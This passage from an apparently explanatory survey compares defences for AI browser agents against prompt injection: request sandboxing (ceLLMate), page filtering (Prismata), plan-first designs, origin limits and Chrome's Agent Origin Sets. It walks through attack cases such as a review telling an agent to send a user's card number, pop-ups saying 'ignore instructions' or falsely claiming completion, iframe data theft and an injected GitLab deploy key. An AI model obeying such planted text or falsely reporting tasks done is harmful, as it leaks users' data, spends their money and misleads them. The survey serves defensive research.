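The first $49 order would pass and raise the counter, so the extension would block the second order whatever its price. Meng and colleagues call such rules stateful policies. They plan to store the agent's past actions, with the arguments of each action, inside the extension, following StatefulAuth, a system for cloud services that two of them helped to write. The version they describe does not yet do this, so its $50 limit applies to each order and not to the agent's total spending.

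The extension could keep a running total instead of a counter. It would add each order to what the agent had already spent, so the second coffee maker would bring the total to 98 and the order would fail. This would suit a user who wants several small things within a budget, but it is too loose for someone who wants one coffee maker, since the agent could still place several cheap orders.

It's also not obvious when the counter should go up. If the extension counts an order as soon as the browser sends it, a declined card uses up the only permitted attempt. If it waits for Amazon to confirm, a hijacked agent may be able to send a second order before the first confirmation arrives. The extension could count the order when it's sent and undo the count if the order fails, but it would have to recognise the failure. Chrome's request interface gives extensions the status and headers of a response,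 but a page that reports a declined card may have the same status and headers as an ordinary successful page. The site's developers would probably need to describe in the sitemap what a failed order looks like.

### When the displayed total is out of date

The saved total can also be wrong for a single order. Suppose the checkout page shows one coffee maker at $49, and the agent raises the quantity to two and immediately clicks the order button. The page sends the new quantity to Amazon in one request and shows the old total until Amazon replies. If the order goes out before the reply arrives, the background script still has $49 saved, so it approves the order and Amazon charges $98.

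Meng and colleagues describe this as a race condition and attribute it to an agent acting before its previous action has taken full effect. It can happen even under their assumption that the agent performs one action at a time, because the click that changes the quantity finishes before its effects do.

The page will usually have caught up by the time the model has chosen its next action. But some agents let the model choose several actions in one turn, and the runtime can carry them out in quick succession. An attacker who knows about the delay could ask for such a sequence, and an agent could also produce one by accident.

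Meng and colleagues propose a remedy called "browser lockout". The browser would refuse a new action until all the effects of the previous one had settled, including its network requests and changes to the page. The site's developers would have to specify which requests must finish before others may go out. The extension would watch for the responses to those requests, and a separate proxy between the agent and the browser would hold back the agent's commands until the extension gave the signal.

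Meng and colleagues have not yet built this program, and it would weaken one of ceLLMate's advantages, which is that the extension can work with any agent because it only inspects requests. A program that delays commands must be placed where it can receive them. That is feasible for an agent built on Playwright, but for an agent inside the browser, such as Gemini in Chrome, the vendor would have to cooperate.

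A narrower fix might be enough for the coffee maker. The extension sees both the request that changes the cart and the one that places the order. It could cancel any order request sent while a cart change was still waiting for a reply, or before the content script had reported the new total. The agent would have to click again, but nobody would need to control its commands. Amazon could also include the expected total in the order request and reject the order if the real total was different. The extension could then read the total from the request instead of the page.

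Meng and colleagues assume that only the agent makes changes. If the user adds something to the same cart from a phone, neither the lockout nor the narrower fix in the extension would detect it, but Amazon's server-side check would.

### Where to intercept the requests

Meng and colleagues considered intercepting requests through Chrome's debugging interface and by altering functions inside the page before settling on an extension. A designer could also use a proxy outside the browser or change the browser itself. These options differ in how hard they are to bypass, how much they can inspect, and who can install them.

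| Interception point | Authority over requests | Detail it can see | Who can deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network proxy | High, if the browser has no other way out | Requests and responses after decryption, but not the displayed page | Whoever manages the computer or network |
| Modified browser | High | Requests, responses, pages and tabs | The browser's maker, or a team that maintains its own version |
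| Chrome DevTools Protocol | High while the debugging connection is open | Requests and responses in detail, and the page | Developers who start the browser through automation tools |
| Patched page functions | Low | Only requests that scripts make through those functions | Anyone who can run a script in the page |
| Browser extension | High for the requests Chrome shows it | Requests and their bodies, and pages through content scripts | In Chrome, mainly administrators |

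A network proxy is a separate program that passes messages between the browser and the internet. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy needs its own certificate on the computer to read it. Willison (2025), in *httpjail*, described an experimental tool by Ammar Bandukwala that filters coding agents' traffic this way. The tool runs the agent as an isolated process and blocks most traffic that bypasses the proxy. Users write the rules in JavaScript or as separate programs, so a proxy can distinguish between requests as finely as ceLLMate does.

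The price of the coffee maker is harder for a proxy to check. The proxy could search the checkout page for the total as it arrives from Amazon, but if a script in the page calculates or updates the total, the displayed figure may never pass through the proxy. A proxy also can't easily separate the agent's requests from the user's if both are working in the same browser. ceLLMate avoids this problem by giving the agent its own browser session.

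A modified browser is in principle the most capable option. Its code could read the total, identify the tab, and hold the order until the page had stopped changing. But only the company behind the browser can ship these changes to most users. Anyone else has to maintain a separate version and persuade people to switch.

Automation tools control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol, which lets a program observe, change and block requests and responses. Meng and colleagues rejected it because Chrome has to start with a debugging port open. That is normal for agents built on Playwright or Puppeteer, but not for agents inside ordinary browsers.

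Patching is the easiest option to install and the weakest. Scripts in a page usually send requests through two built-in functions, `fetch` and `XMLHttpRequest`, and the sandbox can replace these with versions that check each request first. But the website's own code can replace them again, and the browser doesn't use them when it moves to a new page. Amazon's order request seems to be sent by such a move, since the checkout page is already gone when the extension intercepts the request. If so, a sandbox that relied on patching would miss the only request in the example that spends money.

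An extension avoids these problems and doesn't require starting the browser in a special way. To inspect every request, it needs permission for every website, because Google requires access to both the requested address and the site that started the request. Even with that permission, Chrome hides some requests that are central to its own operation, as well as the individual messages on a WebSocket connection.

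Chrome drops a request if any extension cancels it, so other extensions cannot overrule ceLLMate's blocks. They could still redirect or alter requests that ceLLMate allows.

### What Chrome lets an extension block

Chrome's current extension format, Manifest V3, makes ceLLMate harder to distribute than Meng and colleagues suggest. They describe the extension as holding requests while it inspects them and decides whether to block them. According to Google, only extensions that an administrator installs through a management policy can now do this, a restriction Meng and colleagues do not mention.

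Google's guide for extension developers, *Replace blocking web request listeners*, explains the change. Under the previous format, any number of extensions could make a page wait while they ran their own code on each request, which slowed pages down and required permissions that Google considers invasive. Ordinary extensions now have to give Chrome a list of rules in advance, which Chrome applies itself.

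Companies can still deploy the full sandbox. Simeon Vincent of Chrome's extensions team named two policies that let an extension block web requests, `ExtensionInstallForcelist` and `ExtensionSettings`, in a reply to Sheraz (2022), *Web request blocking support*. An administrator can use either policy to install the extension on employees' browsers. The extension doesn't have to be in Chrome's public store, since Google's *Configure ExtensionSettings policy* describes a field for the address from which the browser should download it.

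An ordinary extension can do a fair amount with rules alone. Google's *chrome.declarativeNetRequest* describes rules that block or allow requests by address, method and type of content. Debian's *declarative_net_request.idl*, a copy of the Chromium source file that defines these rules, also lists the browser tab among the conditions. An extension could therefore sandbox a single tab with a few rules:

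- at priority 1, block everything;
- at priority 2, allow Amazon and the servers on its allowlist;
- at priority 3, block the requests for orders and changes of address.

Chrome applies the matching rule with the highest priority, so the agent could browse Amazon and fill a cart but not buy anything. This already stops the attack with the television. It may be enough protection for a user who only wants the agent to find a coffee maker and plans to buy it themselves.

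A price limit doesn't fit this scheme because the rules cannot run a function and don't show the extension what a request contains. Google lets extensions change these rules while the browser is running, so an extension could block orders until the content script reports a total of $50 or less, then remove the block. But the extension would then decide before the order instead of when the order arrives. If the total rose from $49 to $98, it would have to restore the block before the agent clicked, which adds another delay to the one that already affects the displayed total.

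The counter has the same weakness. Ordinary extensions can still watch requests, so one could notice the first order and then block later ones, but two orders in quick succession might both get through before the new rule took effect. The loss is clearer for the GitLab token, because an ordinary extension can block all token creation but cannot limit it to read-only tokens, since the scopes are in the request's body.

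Meng and colleagues want ceLLMate to serve companies that impose rules on their staff, experts who write their own rules, and people who only type a task. Chrome's restriction suits companies, which often already manage their employees' browsers. Home users could set the necessary policy on their own computers, but those who most need automatic protection are the least likely to do so. Google or another browser maker would have to provide the full design for them.

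Firefox is more permissive and still lets ordinary extensions block requests in this way under Manifest V3, according to *intercept network requests* in the documentation for Extension.js, a toolkit for building extensions. This is of limited use for now because ChatGPT's extension, Gemini's auto browse and Claude for Chrome all run in Chrome.

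## The case for filtering the page and the elements an agent may use

By the time a sandbox such as ceLLMate cancels a hijacked agent's request, the agent has already read the attacker's text and is following it. It may go on to misuse whatever the policy allows, or tell the user that the job is done when it isn't. If a filter removes the planted text before the agent reads the page, the agent can carry on with the user's task.

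Page filtering matters most for attacks that need no forbidden request, such as the false answers that Chen and colleagues found easier to produce than unwanted changes. A page filter also doesn't need a map of the website. Meng and colleagues wrote 51 entries by hand for GitLab's project functions alone, and a filter that can interpret the layout of an unfamiliar page avoids that work.

### Cross-site prompting

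*Prismata* (Villa, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter of this kind, built at UC Berkeley. The filter addresses what the paper calls cross-site prompting, in which an attacker places text on an honest site and the visitor's agent follows it. The name is based on cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets code to run inside another site's page.

In their example, Alice asks her agent to order the best-reviewed bow from a shop. Eve has written a review of the bow that tells the agent to reply with Alice's credit card details. The agent sends Eve the card number through the shop's own customer reply feature, so despite its name, the attack takes place entirely on the shop's site.

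A filter must know what a page's buttons do before it can decide which ones Alice's task needs. It learns this by reading the page, which includes Eve's review. If the filter gives the whole page to a language model, Eve can write her review to fool that model instead of the agent. Villa and colleagues call this the web entanglement problem, and their design tries to solve it by showing the model very little at a time.

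### How Prismata labels a page

Prismata runs between the agent and the browser. After every action, it captures the page, labels its elements and passes a filtered copy to the agent. The live page stays as it was. A much simplified version of the shop's page might look like this:

```
page
  header
    account menu
      "Change password" button
  main
    product
      "Add to cart" button
    section "Customer reviews"
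      review card
        text of Eve's review
        "Reply" button
```

Villa and colleagues use the term "critical path" for the chain of elements from the top of this tree down to something the agent can click or fill in. The path to "Change password" runs through the page, the header and the account menu. Eve's review isn't on that path, and it isn't on the path to "Reply" either, because the review text and the button sit side by side in the review card.

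The labelling works as follows:

1. A language model reads the task, without any of the page, and decides whose content the task needs. The choices are the site's developers, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and outsiders such as advertisers.
2. For each button, link and field, a model reads the task and that element's critical path, and decides whether the task needs the element. Villa and colleagues call this the action gate.
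3. Separately, a model works down the tree and labels each element by who wrote it. It can read the element and those above it, but nothing below or beside it. When it meets a sign that other people's content is coming, such as the heading "Customer reviews", it gives everything underneath the same label without reading further.
4. Ordinary program code applies the results. It removes content the task doesn't need and makes other people's content read-only if the task does need it.

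An element gets the lower of the two permissions from steps 2 and 3:

permission = min(action gate, authorship label)

Alice's agent can therefore use "Add to cart". It can read the reviews, since the task depends on them, but it can't press "Reply", which is under the reviews heading. It also can't change the password, because the action gate classifies that as irrelevant to buying a bow. If the agent tries either, Prismata rejects the action before it reaches the browser.

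The third step borrows from K. J. Biba's 1977 report on protecting data integrity. In Biba's model, a trusted process may not read less trusted data, and a less trusted process may not write to more trusted data. Prismata adapts the first rule by hiding an element's contents from the model that is labelling it. It adapts the second by not allowing an element to have a more trusted label than the one above it, so labels can only lose privilege on the way down. However, Biba's rules apply to labels that somebody has already assigned, while Prismata has to guess the labels, and its guesses can be wrong even when the rules are followed.

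### How often the attacker's text is on the path

The design fails safely if Eve's text is off the path to the button she wants, or if a heading or similar sign comes before her text. The dangerous case is when her text is on the path with no such sign before it, because the labelling model then has to read the text. For instance, a shop might put a customer's chosen display name in an unmarked element that also contains a button.

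To find out how common this is, Villa and colleagues collected 5,664 pages, half from an archive of popular public sites and half from recordings of people doing tasks on the web. They found 90,408 pieces of untrusted content, of which only 1,086 (1.2%) had anything clickable or fillable beneath them. A warning sign came first in all but 94 of those cases, or about 0.1% of all the untrusted pieces.

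Villa and colleagues reduce this further, to 15 cases (0.017%), by excluding 79 ordinary links. A link on a well-built site only fetches a page and changes nothing, and they treat links to other sites as outside the scope of cross-site prompting. Excluding links to other sites is awkward, because a link to an attacker's site is a common way to steal data.

The percentages also make the remaining risk look smaller than it may be. They count pieces of content, most of which are places where an attacker would gain nothing by writing. An attacker can choose where to write and needs only one suitable place on a site. The percentages also depend on annotations made by language models. The team used pages it had checked by hand to tune the instructions for identifying untrusted content, but it gives no error rate for the resulting annotations.

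### What the attack tests found

Villa and colleagues tested Prismata in WebArena, a set of working copies of websites that includes a shop, a forum and GitLab. The agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini. Each attack showed the agent an ad-like pop-up designed to send it to a malicious site. One pop-up offered a one-click shortcut to the goal, another said the task was complete, and the third told the agent to ignore its instructions. An attack counted as successful if the agent clicked or filled in the planted content.

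| Pop-up | Attack success, without and with Prismata | Task success, without and with Prismata |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 63.9%, 2.1% | 11.2%, 24.4% |
| Fake completion | 92.5%, 0.0% | 2.3%, 24.8% |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0%, 0.0% | 0.0%, 19.9% |
| Average of the three | 85.5%, 0.7% | 4.5%, 23.0% |
| No attack | n/a | 29.9%, 26.6% |

The task figures are the best evidence for putting defenses at the page level. A rule against unknown websites would also have kept the agent off the malicious site, but it wouldn't have stopped the agent from treating its unfinished task as complete. With Prismata, the agent did nearly as well under attack as it did without an attack. However, Prismata reduced the number of tasks the agent completed on clean pages by about one ninth.

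These pop-ups are easy to filter, though, because hardly any task needs advertisements, so Prismata can remove them without judging what they contain. When the task requires the attacker's text, as with Alice's reviews or the GitHub issue in the attack on Operator, Prismata leaves the text readable, and that text may still hijack the agent. Prismata then only limits which elements the hijacked agent can use, which is much the same kind of protection as a sandbox offers.

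The paper has little evidence on that harder case. Its most direct test used WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections, with an attack that tries to change the email address on the user's account. The attack succeeded once in 21 attempts without Prismata and never with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Villa and colleagues also report tests of adaptive versions of the three pop-ups on 20 tasks. These attacks succeeded 65% to 100% of the time against the agent without Prismata and never against the agent with it. The threat model includes an attacker who tries over several rounds to fool the labelling, but the paper doesn't explain how the team revised its attacks or how many rounds it ran. The result needs independent replication, given how many defences failed once Nasr and colleagues attacked them persistently.

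Prismata works on text, so it doesn't protect agents that look at screenshots, and it needs many calls to a model. In a 20-task test, the model calls added up to about 1,650 seconds without Prismata and 4,130 seconds with it, though some can run in parallel. Reusing labels between similar pages limited the cost increase to about 50%, from $1.11 to $1.62 for the 20 tasks.

### Planning before looking

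Settling the plan before any model reads the page can also keep planted text from steering an agent. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that operate a whole computer, including its browser. Its design uses two models, following a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. A planner reads only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task. A second model looks at the screen and answers the program's queries, but it can't alter the program.

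The planner can't predict what will be on the screen, so it has to write branches for whatever might appear. Each branch observes, verifies and then acts. To handle a possible cookie notice, the program prompts the second model to describe the screen. It then has a model compare the description with the statement "a cookie notice is visible". If they match, the program requests the notice's location and clicks there. An instruction on the page to email the user's passwords has no effect, because the program contains no such step.

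Planning without seeing the pages is hard. The programs average 213 lines and about 40 branches, and roughly half of their steps never run. Under this design, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 31 of 109 tasks on the first attempt and 62 within five. The 109 appear to be the tasks it had completed without the defence.

Foerster and colleagues also showed that branch steering works against their own design. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertising banner, and because the program already had a step for clicking cookie notices, the agent clicked the advertisement without departing from its plan. Checking the screen against the page's code worked when the code marked the banner as an advertisement, but failed when an attacker could label the banner as a cookie notice in the code. They also had a second vision model confirm the first one's answer, but small changes to a banner's pixels got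 past that check. They conclude that any defence of this kind for such agents can only work some of the time.

Later results were worse. In *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) built a set of attacks aimed at this weakness. The attacks succeeded 89.5% of the time against the earlier design and 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent with no separate planner. In their new system, COBRA, the planner attaches limits to each branch, such as which addresses the agent may contact and what values it may send. A modified version of ceLLMate enforces these limits on outgoing requests. COBRA blocked all 199 attacks, although the same team designed both the attacks and the defence.

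Researchers who began by checking the screen now rely on checking requests. This shift lends support to ceLLMate's approach, but the support isn't independent, since Ilia Shumailov worked on all three systems.

### Whether the semantic gap remains

Meng and colleagues' semantic-gap objection applies less to Prismata than to a rule about screen coordinates, because Prismata attaches permissions to elements. "Change password" therefore stays disabled wherever it appears on the screen. The site's developers usually write the words that identify the button, and if none of Eve's text is on the path, she can't influence how the model interprets them.

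However, Prismata still has to infer what a button does from its name and surroundings, and some buttons have only an icon. Its permissions are also coarse. Prismata can enable or disable an order button, but it can't allow the button only when the total is under $50.

Prismata checks actions aimed at page elements, but an agent can also act without touching any element, for example by opening a web address directly. The agent in the main WebArena tests had no command for opening an address of its choice, but most real browser agents have one. A hijacked agent could use that command to open an attacker's address with stolen data in the URL, so Prismata would need a separate limit on where the agent can go.

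The objection applies more fully to the design by Foerster and colleagues, in which the program clicks wherever the second model points. They accept this, but point out in the design's defence that desktop programs have no equivalent of the HTTP layer, so a request check can't simply be extended to them. That matters for agents that run a whole computer, but much less for agents that work only in web pages.

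### What a mistake costs

Both approaches depend on somebody or something describing the website correctly. They go wrong in different ways:

| Mistake | Result | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Prismata leaves an unneeded element usable | A hijacked agent can use it | That element, and later pages that reuse the label |
| Prismata withholds an element the task needs | The agent may fail the task | That element, and often everything beneath it |
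| A ceLLMate sitemap omits a dangerous request | The request goes through | Everyone who relies on the sitemap, until somebody corrects it |
| A ceLLMate sitemap gives a request the wrong name | The rules allow or block the wrong action | Everyone who relies on the sitemap, until somebody corrects it |

To measure labelling errors, Villa and colleagues had an expert label 20 pages, at about an hour each, and compared the results with those of six models. GPT-5.4-nano was the most cautious. The expert also allowed 98.7% of the elements that the model left available, but the model withheld about 17% of the elements that the expert allowed. The pages contained no attacks, so the comparison doesn't show how the models label pages written to deceive them. Villa and colleagues warn that a model with a good average can still mislabel the element that matters.

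The rule that labels can only lose privilege makes some labelling errors worse and limits the effect of others. If the labelling model mislabels the main part of the shop's page as user content, everything inside it becomes read-only, including "Add to cart". But if Eve gets the model to mislabel something, she affects only elements that have her text on their path.

Zingrillo and colleagues ran 19 attacks from WASP against COBRA, with and without sitemaps. Without them, COBRA could only restrict which sites the agent contacted, so it blocked the five attacks that went to another site, but the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on succeeded. In one of those, the user had asked for a comment on a GitLab issue, and the injection made the agent add a deploy key, a credential for reaching a project's code. With ceLLMate's sitemaps for GitLab and Reddit, COBRA blocked all 19. A sitemap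 missing one entry would expose only one action, but that action would be as unprotected as those in the 14 successful attacks.

The effect of a gap in the sitemap also depends on how the system handles requests the sitemap doesn't list. ceLLMate allows them on approved sites, so a gap helps the attacker, while COBRA blocks them, so a gap stops the user's task. That could happen often, because the team's tool for automatically drafting sitemaps found every operation needed for only 18 of 25 web tasks. On the other seven, the agent would have been stuck until a person added the missing operations.

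An attacker can't create a gap in a sitemap by writing a clever review, but can find an existing one, because ceLLMate's design has websites publish their sitemaps. The attacker can compare the published list with the requests the site accepts and use a missing one against many people. The site's developers can make the same comparison first, and one correction protects everyone. They can't correct Prismata's labels in advance this way, because a model produces them while the agent is working and nobody reviews them.

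For a bank or a code-hosting site, where a single wrong action can do serious harm, a sitemap that people can test seems more dependable. On a small shop's site that nobody has mapped, Prismata's inferred labels may be the only protection against misuse of the site's own features. The two can work together, since Prismata changes what the agent reads and ceLLMate checks what the browser sends. Eve would then need both a wrong label and a gap in the sitemap for the same action. Neither team has tested that combination.

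## The case for limiting which websites an agent may use

Limiting which websites an agent may use avoids most of the work that the other approaches require. Prismata has to infer what each button does, and ceLLMate needs somebody to list a site's requests. A browser already tracks the origin of every page it loads, so it can block a shopping agent from the user's banking site even if nobody has analyzed the bank's site or the shop's.

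Limiting an agent to certain websites can remove most of what it could misuse if hijacked. A person may be logged in to thirty websites, but a typical task needs only one or two. The limit depends on a page's origin, which an attacker can't change by planting clever wording in a product review, though that wording can fool a model that judges the page's text. Browser makers can add the limit without waiting for websites to publish anything, as Google has begun to do in Chrome.

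### How agents get around the same-origin policy

The same-origin policy governs only scripts, so an agent can carry data from one site to another. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested how seven products handle this, using the versions available in late January and early February: Brave's Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Microsoft Edge with Copilot, Firefox with Claude, and Perplexity's Comet.

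Their attack uses an iframe, which is a web page displayed inside another web page:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which contains an iframe showing a page from a site where the user is logged in.
2. The user asks the agent to summarise the page.
3. Planted text tells the agent to include the iframe in its summary and type the summary into a form.
4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the private data.

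The agent could read the iframe, although the attacker's own scripts could not, and the full attack worked on Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the preconditions, so the attack should work on them if the planted text steers the agent. Roesner and Kohlbrenner did not demonstrate that step on these three. They conclude that in such products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

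The attack works only if the sensitive site lets other sites embed it and its cookies still work when it is embedded. Many sites forbid embedding to prevent attacks like this. But a malicious advertisement in an iframe can also steal from the page around it, and in that case the sensitive site doesn't have to be embeddable.

The products differed mainly in how much access to the browser they gave the agent. Most of the riskier ones let it use the browser much as a person would. The most restrictive ones gave it only limited information about a page in a fixed format, which is safer but rules out many tasks. Roesner and Kohlbrenner considered Brave, Edge and Firefox safer for this reason, and specifically warned about Claude for Chrome because it can insert its own scripts into pages. OpenAI declined their report because it lacked a complete prompt injection attack, although the paper describes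 a full proof of concept on Atlas. Atlas has since closed, and the other products may have changed.

An agent can also leak private data from a page it visited earlier. In *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents do a task with private data on one page, then visit a second page containing a planted request for that data. Atlas wrote the exact data into the second page in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, did so in 92 of 150. The pages were imitations of real sites, and the team ran each combination of page types only three times on these two products, so the totals are more informative than the differences between sites.

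Nothing leaked when the agents visited the same pages one after the other without the planted text. But when the private page was in an iframe and the user asked for a summary of the whole page, written in a text box, the open-source browser BrowserOS copied private data into the outer page every time, even without an attacker.

### Trail of Bits' four violations

Trail of Bits used its attacks to classify the ways data crosses boundaries it shouldn't. These boundaries separate the agent's chat, the servers that run its model, the websites the user visits, and the rest of the internet.

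| Violation | What happens | An attack that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text enters the chat | A planted document made the agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the Moon |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent read a name from a page where the user was logged in |
| Reverse context in | Data from the chat changes the user's state on a website or in the browser | The agent opened a login link and signed the user in to the attacker's account |
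| Context out | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent opened an address that contained the user's name |

Stealing private data from a website requires the first, second and fourth together. Limiting which websites the agent may use can prevent this by keeping it away from either the private page or the place where the attacker collects the data. The limit does little against injection alone, because an attacker can make the agent give a false answer without sending it to another site.

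Trail of Bits proposes a strict extension of the same-origin policy. The browser would keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the chat. With an empty list, the agent could send requests anywhere. With one origin on the list, it could contact only that origin. With two or more, it could send no requests, because nobody can tell which of them influenced the model.

Limiting an agent to one site would stop the theft of data between sites, but it would also stop the agent from reading a recipe on one site and ordering the ingredients on another. Many of the tasks people want agents to do involve two sites.

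Wang and colleagues propose a looser rule, SOPGuard, which they built into BrowserOS. SOPGuard labels everything the agent reads with its origin and passes the label on to anything the agent derives from it, such as a summary or an average. Before the agent types text into a page, SOPGuard makes this check:

ask the user if the text carries any origin other than the page's own.

In its developers' benchmark, SOPGuard eliminated unapproved leaks and made tasks take about 2% to 6% longer. The difficult part is labelling what the agent writes with the origins it drew on. Attaching every origin the agent has visited would cause constant alarms, so SOPGuard prompts the agent's own model to list the sources it used. The lists from GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 closely matched human labels. But the accuracy test used ordinary requests, and an attacker who can steer the model may also be able to influence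 the list.

The check also interrupts people who want the agent to move data between sites. *SPIDES* (2026), which proposes a different way to track information in browser agents, describes a task that requires copying a product name from one site to another. SOPGuard would ask for approval even though the name isn't private and the user already asked for the transfer. People who see many of these requests may start to approve them without reading them.

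### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google's design tries to settle in advance which sites may exchange data, so that the user doesn't have to approve each transfer. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls it Agent Origin Sets. For each session, Chrome keeps two sets of origins:

- Read-only origins, whose content the agent may see.
- Read-writable origins, where the agent may also click and type.

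For the recipe task, the recipe site would be read-only and the grocer's site read-writable. Text planted in a comment on the recipe could still make the agent order the wrong food, but the agent couldn't open the user's webmail and could enter information only on the grocer's site. If the recipe page contained an advertisement in an iframe from another origin, Chrome would not show that iframe to the model. This would also defeat the iframe attack that Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated, provided the embedded site was unrelated to the task.

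The planner, the model that reads pages and chooses actions, can propose a new origin but can't add one itself. A separate gating function decides whether the origin is relevant to the task. Google doesn't expose this function to untrusted web content, so an attacker can't give it instructions directly. Chrome also runs a check when a page, rather than the planner, tries to send the agent to a new origin.

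An agent can send data by opening an address as well as by typing, so restricting where it types isn't enough. It could, for example, add a stolen name to the end of a link and follow it. Chrome therefore uses a fixed check, rather than a model's judgement, to restrict model-written addresses to known, public ones.

*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to read an update about a billing export and summarise the next steps. A note planted in the page says that the export is blocked until somebody clears an "access review", and links to a consent page on a different origin, where the agent can grant access to the user's account. A gate that uses only the user's request can block the agent from acting on the consent page, because summarising the update doesn't require it. The decision would be much harder if the user had asked the agent to complete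 the export, because a real export might need that consent. Payments and logins raise the same problem, since they often pass through sites the user never mentioned.

### The critic and the confirmations

Google adds a second check for actions on sites the agent may use. After the planner proposes an action, a separate Gemini model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the page's unfiltered content. If it rejects the action, it returns a reason so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user.

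Parker admits that the critic has less context than the planner but argues that it also has a simpler job. Because the critic sees metadata about the action instead of the page, it may be unable to tell what a button labelled "Continue" does. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic directly. A hijacked planner still chooses the action that the critic reviews, and possibly some of the text that describes it.

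As a last check, Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a site on a list of sensitive ones, such as banks and medical sites, and before it signs in with a saved password. The agent also "will try to pause" before purchases, messages and other consequential actions. This pause is probably less reliable than the check for sensitive sites, because software must recognise that an action is consequential instead of just comparing an address with a list.

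### What Chrome enforces now

The first version was simpler than the design. Parker wrote that it tracked only the read-writable set, but did not explain how it handled reading. Chrome with Gemini still met the preconditions for Roesner and Kohlbrenner's iframe attack when they tested it about two months later. This suggests that Chrome was not yet hiding unrelated iframes from the model, at least in the mode they tested.

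In a newer account from August, *Future Mode Part 2*, Berschadski (2026) writes that Chrome limits the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", and he describes the critic and the confirmations much as Parker did. He doesn't mention the two sets, so it remains unclear whether the read-only set has shipped. He also describes additions for companies, including a browsing history that marks which pages the agent opened and rules against agents or employees moving sensitive data.

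Neither post gives an error rate for the gate or the critic. Google tests its defences on automatically generated malicious sites and offers up to $20,000 to researchers who breach the agent's security boundaries. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* still describes the agent as experimental and makes users responsible for what it does.

### Site lists and logged-out browsing

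Other products let people choose the sites themselves, as ChatGPT's Chrome extension does with site-by-site approval. Company administrators can control where Google's auto browse may act through two policies, `GeminiActOnWebAllowedForURLs` and `GeminiActOnWebBlockedForURLs`, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*. The feature is not yet available to managed users, according to the same page, but Berschadski already presents it as a tool for employees in an August post.

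Comet accepts more than 500 of the policies that administrators use for Chromium browsers, as Morales explains in Perplexity's help pages. These include lists of allowed and blocked websites. The lists appear to be general browser settings, so a company that uses them to keep the agent out of its payroll system may also keep its employees out.

An administrator's list of allowed sites doesn't depend on a model to guess which sites are relevant, but the same list applies to every task. If an employee needs the agent to use the company's customer database on Monday and a travel site on Tuesday, both go on the list, and a hijacked agent can use either one on both days. Chrome's gate can choose a smaller set of sites for each task, but it may choose wrongly.

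Keeping the agent logged out is a more drastic option. OpenAI advises it where the task allows, and Trail of Bits recommends running the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's cookies or history. A hijacked agent that visits the user's bank then finds only the login page. But the agent also can't read the user's email or reorder a past purchase. The user could log in to a single site inside the separate browser, which limits the agent to that account without a list of sites. This arrangement seems to suit research and price comparison, but not the office work that vendors now advertise.

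### One website, many powers

Suppose a user asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue. The agent has to click and type on gitlab.com, so that origin must be read-writable. If the user owns the project, the same access allows the agent to delete it. The comment form and the project's settings share a scheme, host and port, so no rule about origins can allow one and forbid the other. ceLLMate's policies can, because they name the two requests separately. Chrome might still ask the user to confirm the deletion, but that would be a separate protection based on recognising the action.

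Most of the WASP attacks that Zingrillo and colleagues ran against COBRA stay on one site. That proportion depends on which attacks the benchmark's designers chose, and real attackers may prefer others.

Data theft doesn't always need a second site. In a case from *SPIDES*, a direct message on a social network instructs the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile, where anyone can read it. In a similar attack by Trail of Bits on Instagram, a malicious direct message got the agent to collect contact names or pieces of other messages. The agent could send these back through Instagram's own chat if it had a tool for using the page. Even Trail of Bits's proposed strict rule would permit this, since only one origin is involved.

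An origin can also include more than a user expects. Google Docs and Google Forms both use the host docs.google.com, so an agent allowed to edit the user's documents can also fill in a form an attacker has created. Atlas was especially prone to this in Wang and colleagues' tests, writing private data into imitation Google Forms in 29 of 30 runs.

### Allowlists for coding agents

The makers of coding agents, which write and run programs, already rely on limiting the destinations their agents can reach. Docker's example configuration blocks everything except Anthropic's model service, two software package registries, and GitHub. The security company PromptArmor lists where administrators can set allowed domains in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The approach suits coding agents better than browser agents because most programming tasks need the same few services, whereas a user may send a browser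 agent to almost any website.

GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a system that redirects the agent's web traffic to a proxy. When the agent opens an encrypted connection, the proxy reads the server's unencrypted name from the start of the exchange, checks it against a blocklist and then an allowlist, and refuses the connection if the name is on neither. Because the proxy doesn't decrypt the traffic, this check is easy to install, but it can't distinguish a request that reads a file on GitHub from one that deletes a repository.

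GitLab's agents have the problem from the earlier example. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox*, its automated jobs, called flows, can reach only a few domains by default, and nobody can remove the GitLab server from that list. GitLab's security guidance notes that these jobs also carry an access token belonging to the user who started them. The allowlist therefore keeps the agent from contacting a stranger's server, but the agent still has a credential for the server that holds the user's projects. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* adds that the network limits don't apply to agents running in a code editor or in GitLab's chat.

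GitLab plans a beta feature that would let project owners decide, for each of an agent's tools, whether to allow it, ask a person first, or block it. Such rules don't work for a browser agent, which has no named tools to restrict.

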